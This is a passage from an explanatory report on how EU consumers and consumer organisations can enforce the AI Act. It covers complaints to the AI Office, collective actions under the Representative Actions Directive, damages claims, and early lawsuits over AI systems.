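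The Act gives BEUC some support. The Council's 2022 version required only that authorities be organised in a way that safeguards objectivity and impartiality, but Article 70 of the final Act requires them to exercise their powers independently. The GDPR requires "complete independence", with detailed guarantees on appointments, dismissal and budgets. A ministry department could probably serve as a market surveillance authority under the AI Act, but not as a data protection authority. This matters most when a complaint concerns a system that the government itself uses, and less when it concerns one used by a private bank.

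In 2021, BEUC also asked for a central body of technical experts to help national authorities with their investigations. The Act comes close to this by setting up a scientific panel of independent experts that member states can call on, possibly for a fee.

### Complaints to the AI Office

The Omnibus moved some enforcement from national authorities to the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT. The Office now has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or corporate group that developed the model, and over AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, such as Facebook or Google Search.

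Most credit scoring stays with national authorities, and the Omnibus makes an exception for systems that financial institutions provide themselves. But if a bank bought its scoring system from a company that also developed the underlying model, the AI Office would supervise the supplier while the financial supervisor remained responsible for the bank. A credit applicant would have to send a complaint about biased design to the AI Office and one about a missing explanation to the national supervisor. BEUC asked for clarity about this kind of overlap in 2021.

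BEUC welcomed the shift conditionally. It thought a stronger AI Office could make enforcement more efficient, but doubted that the Office had enough staff and stressed that consumers often turn to national authorities first. Its April 2026 paper for the final negotiations, *AI Omnibus*, called for national authorities to be able to open cases against large platforms where the Commission had not acted, and to have the same power over the other systems under the Commission's control. In 2021, BEUC had instead asked for the Commission to be able to step in when national authorities did not act.

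The legislators instead gave national authorities with well-founded suspicions the right to ask the AI Office to look into a matter. The Office must reply within four months, stating either that it intends to act or why it won't. Parliament had wanted a similar guarantee for individuals in 2023. Consumers who complain to the Office have no such deadline, as the Omnibus provides only that the Office "may" use its powers following a complaint under Article 85.

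The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is already online and accepts these complaints from individuals and organisations in any official EU language. Complainants must identify themselves, name the country where the incident happened and describe the alleged infringement in detail. They receive a reference number, and the Office tells them if the matter is outside its remit. It may forward the complaint to a national authority if they consent. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a notice by Latvia's central bank, lists consumers and public interest organisations among those who can use the complaints tool.

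A bank customer could easily send her complaint to the wrong place, because the AI Office's complaint tool leaves the exception for financial institutions off its list of systems outside the Office's competence. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that this list is shorter than the one in the law.

Consumers have no comparable route for complaints about general-purpose models themselves. The complaints tool excludes the rules on these models, which require providers to document their models, respect copyright and, for the most advanced models, limit systemic risks. A separate procedure under Article 89(2) covers these rules, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open only to companies that have built an AI system on somebody else's model, so neither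 BEUC nor the loan applicant can use it. Eligible companies may hesitate to complain because, as PPC Land notes, they would be doing so under their own names about a supplier they depend on.

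## Collective court action by consumer organisations

A complaint to the financial supervisor can't get the loan applicant any compensation, and the supervisor may decide not to act on it. A court must rule on a claim properly brought before it, but few people would sue a bank over one refused loan. BEUC therefore wanted consumer organisations to be able to sue on behalf of everyone affected, under the Representative Actions Directive.

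### How the directive works

*Directive (EU) 2020/1828* requires each member state to have at least one procedure in which qualified entities can sue traders on behalf of consumers. Qualified entities are bodies, often consumer organisations, that a member state has approved to bring such cases. To sue in another country, a private body must be non-profit, have worked publicly to protect consumers for at least a year, be independent of businesses with a stake in the case and disclose its sources of funding. Member states set their own criteria for domestic cases and may approve an organisation for a single lawsuit. The Commission's list of bodies that can sue across borders had 81 entries in June 2026, according to Mondaq.

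The defendant must be a trader that has infringed one of the laws in Annex I of the directive, in a way that harms or may harm consumers collectively. The annex had 68 entries before the AI Act was added, on subjects from package travel to data protection. If a trader breaks a law that is not in the annex, an organisation has to find a listed law that the same conduct also breaks, or a national procedure with a wider scope.

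A qualified entity can ask for two kinds of order. An injunctive measure requires a trader to stop a practice, provisionally or permanently. The entity can seek one without consumers' permission and without proving that anyone lost money or that the trader was at fault. A redress measure gives consumers a remedy such as compensation, repair or a refund.

In an opt-in system, a collective action for redress covers only consumers who sign up, while an opt-out system covers everyone affected except those who leave. Member states choose between the two, but consumers who live in another country must always opt in. According to a post on the blog Transformative Private Law, opt-in redress can miss the victims of AI because people often don't know that a system has put them in a disadvantaged group. For example, an applicant who doesn't know that software scored her won't know to sign up.

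The losing side in a redress case normally pays the winner's costs. Consumers do not pay these costs, though a country may let organisations charge them a modest entry fee. Outside investors may finance a case where national law allows it, as long as they don't steer it against consumers' interests or use it against a competitor. Member states must ensure that costs don't prevent organisations from suing, but they can choose how, and public funding is one option.

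### The case BEUC made in 2022

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it left the Act out of Annex I of the Representative Actions Directive. BEUC responded on 6 December 2022 with the paper *Reasons to add the AI Act to the representative actions directive*. BEUC had taken the same approach in 2021 with *Reasons to add the Digital Markets Act to the Representative Actions Directive*, and legislators added that law, which regulates the largest online platforms.

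The Spanish consumer group CECU, a BEUC member, published its own version of the paper that month, *Razones por las que el Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial...* (2022). CECU argued that the threat of lawsuits would give companies another reason to obey the Act, and that this would also benefit competitors that already complied. It added that injunctions won by consumer organisations would let public authorities concentrate on the worst infringements. CECU saw no reason to treat the AI Act differently from the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the new product safety regulation, which legislators had added or were about to add to the Representative Actions Directive. It also repeated BEUC's earlier point that people were unlikely to sue alone.

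CECU then answered three objections, without saying who had raised them.

One objection to adding the AI Act to Annex I was that the planned AI Liability Directive would be listed there anyway. CECU replied that the liability directive dealt with damages, whereas consumers also needed injunctions, and that it did not contain the rights in the AI Act. This was a good answer, and it became stronger when the Commission later withdrew the liability directive.

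Another objection was that the AI Act is not consumer law. CECU pointed out that the Commission had listed the Act in its 2020 consumer strategy, and argued that a law can protect consumers while also serving other purposes. The annex supports this argument, since it includes the GDPR, parts of the rules on labelling chemicals, and a directive on weighing instruments.

The last objection was that private lawsuits over AI are too complex, so only authorities should enforce the Act. CECU conceded that cases with many claimants and hard-to-measure damage can be complex, but said that by this reasoning the directive itself would not exist. That is true, but AI cases could still be harder than others. The difficulty of measuring many people's damage at once has since determined the outcome of a major case in Germany.

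### From Article 68d to Article 110

Parliament adopted BEUC's proposal in June 2023 as Article 68d. Germany's federation of consumer organisations supported it in vzbv (2023), a paper on the negotiations. The Council's text had no equivalent.

On 2 October 2023, before the third round of negotiations, BEUC wrote to policymakers in support of the new rights Parliament had proposed. The letter, *AI Act* (2023), asked for collective redress and for the rights to complain, to sue an inactive authority, to be told about high-risk systems and to get an explanation. On collective redress, BEUC repeated its argument that the AI Act should be consistent with comparable laws, and added the Data Act to its list of them.

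The final Act adopted Parliament's position on this point, although it left out most of Parliament's wording on complaints. The provision, reproduced in *Article 110 Amendment to Directive (EU) 2020/1828*, is a single sentence that adds the AI Act to Annex I of the directive as point 68. The Digital Services Act already had that number, but the duplication should make no practical difference.

The AI Act came within the Representative Actions Directive on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Matheson's *The Representative Actions Directive and the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*. The AI Omnibus did not postpone Article 110, which made this change, but it postponed most of the duties that a consumer organisation might want to enforce. As a result, nobody can sue a bank for breaching the high-risk rules before 2 December 2027, and lawsuits over systems covered by the exemption for older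 models may remain impossible after that.

It is less clear whether an organisation can sue over banned practices that took place before Article 110 applied. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, eighteen months before Article 110, which doesn't address infringements from that period. The directive covers infringements that ended before the lawsuit began, and when it was introduced, its main transitional rule depended on the date of the lawsuit rather than the date of the infringement. Both points favour the claimant. A defendant would reply that the legislators could have applied Article 110 earlier and chose not to.

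Directives take effect mostly through national law. A national statute that refers to Annex I as amended covers the AI Act automatically, but a country whose statute reproduces the list has to update it.

Companies may still argue that the Act leaves enforcement to public authorities. In March 2026, the German appeal court OLG Bamberg rejected a similar defence under the Digital Services Act. It held in *Zugänglichkeit von De-Personalisierungsoptionen und Meldeverfahren auf sehr großen Online-Plattformen* (2026) that public supervision does not stop a consumer association from seeking an injunction. Article 110 should lead to the same result for the AI Act.

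### Where a right to damages would come from

The directive provides only a procedure, so the claim must be based on another law. Under Article 9, a court can order remedies only "as available under Union or national law". In 2021 BEUC asked for the AI Act to give consumers a right to compensation for material and non-material damage, but the Act does not include one. An organisation seeking damages for a breach of the Act must therefore usually rely on national liability law and prove fault, damage and a causal link between them.

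A 2023 Court of Justice ruling might help consumer organisations bring claims under the AI Act. In Mercedes-Benz Group (C-100/21), which concerned software that weakened a car's emission controls, the Court held that EU rules on vehicle approval also protect individual buyers, who must therefore be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer. A consumer organisation could argue that the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems protect individuals in the same way. This is plausible because the Act expressly aims to protect fundamental rights, but the ruling concerned buyers, and a loan applicant assessed by an AI system has not bought the system.

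The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped consumers prove their claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused what the system did. Consumers would still have needed to prove fault in most cases. vzbv (2022) welcomed the proposal because it would close gaps in product liability law and be added to Annex I. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

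If the legislators had accepted the first objection to BEUC's paper, consumer organisations would now have neither law to sue under. But the withdrawal also removed the rules that would have made damages claims under the AI Act easier to win. The Act also omits BEUC's proposal to reverse the burden of proof, so even a claimant who alleges a banned practice has to prove it.

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) became law and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. BEUC had called for reform of the old rules in *Adapting civil liability rules to the new digital technologies* (2022). The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people don't have to prove fault, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The old directive is the first entry in Annex I of the Representative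 Actions Directive, and references to it count as references to the new one, so consumer organisations can bring collective actions under the new rules too.

The revised Product Liability Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. If an AI-controlled heater burns down a house, for example, the owner can claim. The directive excludes purely financial loss, and according to its recitals, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves, so a woman who pays more for credit because of a biased score cannot claim under it.

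### Ten thousand refused applicants

The following example is invented. In 2028, a bank starts using a new scoring system and refuses loans to 10,000 consumers. The firm that built the system trained it on data containing too few people who had taken career breaks, and it scores such people too low. This breaks the AI Act, which requires training data to be sufficiently representative, and a consumer organisation sues the firm.

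| | Injunction | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | The organisation must prove that the training data fell short | The same, and usually fault as well |
| Causation | No need to show that the flaw changed anyone's result | It must show which applicants would otherwise have got a loan |
| Loss | No proof needed | It must show what the refusal cost them |

Even the breach is hard to prove from outside the company. The explanations applicants receive under Article 86 could reveal a pattern, for instance if many are told that a career break was a main reason for their refusal. Once an organisation has produced the evidence reasonably available to it, the court can order the firm or the bank to disclose more, subject to confidentiality rules. If the organisation wins an injunction, it can use the judgment as evidence in a later damages case against the same company.

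If a fair system would have accepted 1,500 of the 10,000, and each of them paid €400 more for credit elsewhere, the total loss would be €600,000. If the court divided this equally, all 10,000 would get €60. The 8,500 people whom the bank would have refused anyway would be compensated for a loss they never had, while the 1,500 would recover only 15% of theirs. Matching compensation to actual losses would require an expert to rescore every application with a corrected system, and someone to find out what each of the 1,500 did after the refusal. The injunction requires none of this, but it gives a fairer score only to future applicants.

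The organisation might do better to use other laws in Annex I. The consumer credit directive is on the list. Its 2023 replacement, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers demand an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them by automated means. The GDPR has its own right to compensation, which covers non-material damage such as distress. If the bank processed everyone's data unlawfully, the organisation wouldn't have to work out who should have got a loan.

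A consumer organisation claiming compensation would still have to show damage, and courts disagree about whether they can assess distress for a whole group. In April 2026, an appeal court in Berlin rejected a collective claim for GDPR damages against the platform X, as Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026) reports. The court said that harm depends on individual circumstances, such as how sensitive the data was and whether anyone misused it. It refused to award even a minimum sum to every user. The claimant can appeal. An Amsterdam court had taken the opposite view in October 2025.

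### When the defendant is a public authority

CECU cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as its example of mass harm by AI. The tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their benefits. The government resigned over it in January 2021.

The directive would probably not have helped those parents. It covers publicly owned bodies only when they act for purposes relating to their trade, business, craft or profession. A state-owned bank that grants loans clearly qualifies. In BKK Mobil Oil (C-59/12), the Court of Justice also held that a public health insurance fund could be a trader under the law on unfair commercial practices when it gave its members misleading information. A tax authority reclaiming benefits is less like a trader, because it uses powers that no business has. The parents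 would also have to count as consumers.

Annex III of the AI Act covers public benefits, policing and migration, where the deployer is usually a public authority and the people affected may not be consumers. It also covers hiring, and job applicants may not be consumers either, since the directive defines consumers as people acting outside their trade or profession. Article 110 therefore works well for credit and insurance, but many of the people the Act protects must rely on national procedures.

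### National procedures

Spain was the only member state that had not fully written the directive into national law by September 2026, according to BEUC's newsletter *From collective harm to redress* (2026). The Spanish parliament had postponed the deadline for amendments 53 times, and the Commission had threatened to take Spain to court. CECU, which argued for adding the AI Act to the annex, is based in Spain, so it lacks the full procedure in its home country.

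Bulgaria adopted its law in January 2026. The Bulgarian consumer association BNAAC complained in BEUC's March newsletter that a compensation case needs at least ten consumers to opt in, and that parliament had rejected a fund to finance lawsuits. A consumer organisation there might struggle to pay for the expert evidence needed for a case about credit scoring.

Some courts also take a long time to decide whether a case may go ahead. An official evaluation of Dutch collective actions found that this stage took 554 days on average at first instance. According to BEUC's September newsletter, a study of 16 Dutch collective actions under the GDPR, with claims of more than €80 billion, found that organisations had difficulty establishing damage for a whole group.

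### Cases over AI so far

No reported representative action appears to rest on Article 110 yet, but one invoked the AI Act before that article applied. In February 2025, the Dutch foundation SOMI announced lawsuits in Germany against TikTok and X under the Digital Services Act, the GDPR and the AI Act. SOMI's law firm, Spirit Legal, describes them in *Class Actions Filed Against TikTok and X in Germany* (2025). SOMI argued that TikTok's addictive recommendation system falls under the Act's ban on manipulative AI, and demanded €500 to €2,000 per user. SOMI did not need Article 110 to seek damages, because Germany's redress procedure covers consumer claims in general. The claim against X that the Berlin court rejected appears to be one of these lawsuits.

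Three cases against Meta over its AI training relied on other laws. In 2025, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a regional German consumer association, invoked the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act to try to stop Meta from training on its users' public data, but the court refused (Freshfields, 2025). A similar request by SOMI failed that August because it was filed too late, although the court thought Meta had probably broken EU privacy law (Tar, 2025, *Meta sees German injunction bid over AI training rejected in privacy case*). In February 2026, SOMI sued Meta for damages over the training and the design of its chatbot, citing the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (MLex, 2026, *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design*).

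The clearest success so far came from two Dutch non-profits, Offlimits and a victim support fund. On 26 March 2026, an Amsterdam court ordered X and its sister company xAI to stop the chatbot Grok from producing sexual images of people without their consent, on penalty of €100,000 a day each. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the court relied on the GDPR and Dutch tort law. Offlimits won seven weeks after its formal warning, partly because it could test the product itself. It made such a video on the same day the companies wrote that this was impossible. A consumer organisation can't test a bank's scoring system so easily. From 2 December 2026, when the AI Act's own ban on such image generators applies, a qualified entity could base a similar case on the Act.

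A case in Austria comes closest to the loan example. In June 2026, the privacy group noyb, a qualified entity, sought an injunction against the credit agency CRIF, which sells scores to banks, phone companies and online shops. In *Secret scoring join CRIF class action now*, noyb alleges that for 90% of the people in CRIF's database, the score depends mainly on address, gender and age. The case is based on the GDPR, so noyb doesn't have to show that the scoring counts as AI. CRIF argues, among other things, that its scores are not decisive for its customers' decisions, an issue the Court of Justice addressed in SCHUFA.

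noyb is splitting the dispute in the way the directive allows. The injunction comes first and stops the time limit for individual claims from running. A separate damages action is to follow for people who sign up, with an expected €500 each and a fee of €39 that they pay only if they win. In September, noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026) reported that Austria's highest civil court had ruled in separate cases that CRIF may not use data from address brokers who hold it for marketing. noyb had complained to the data protection authority about this trade in March 2021 and won, but says that CRIF and its supplier refused to comply.
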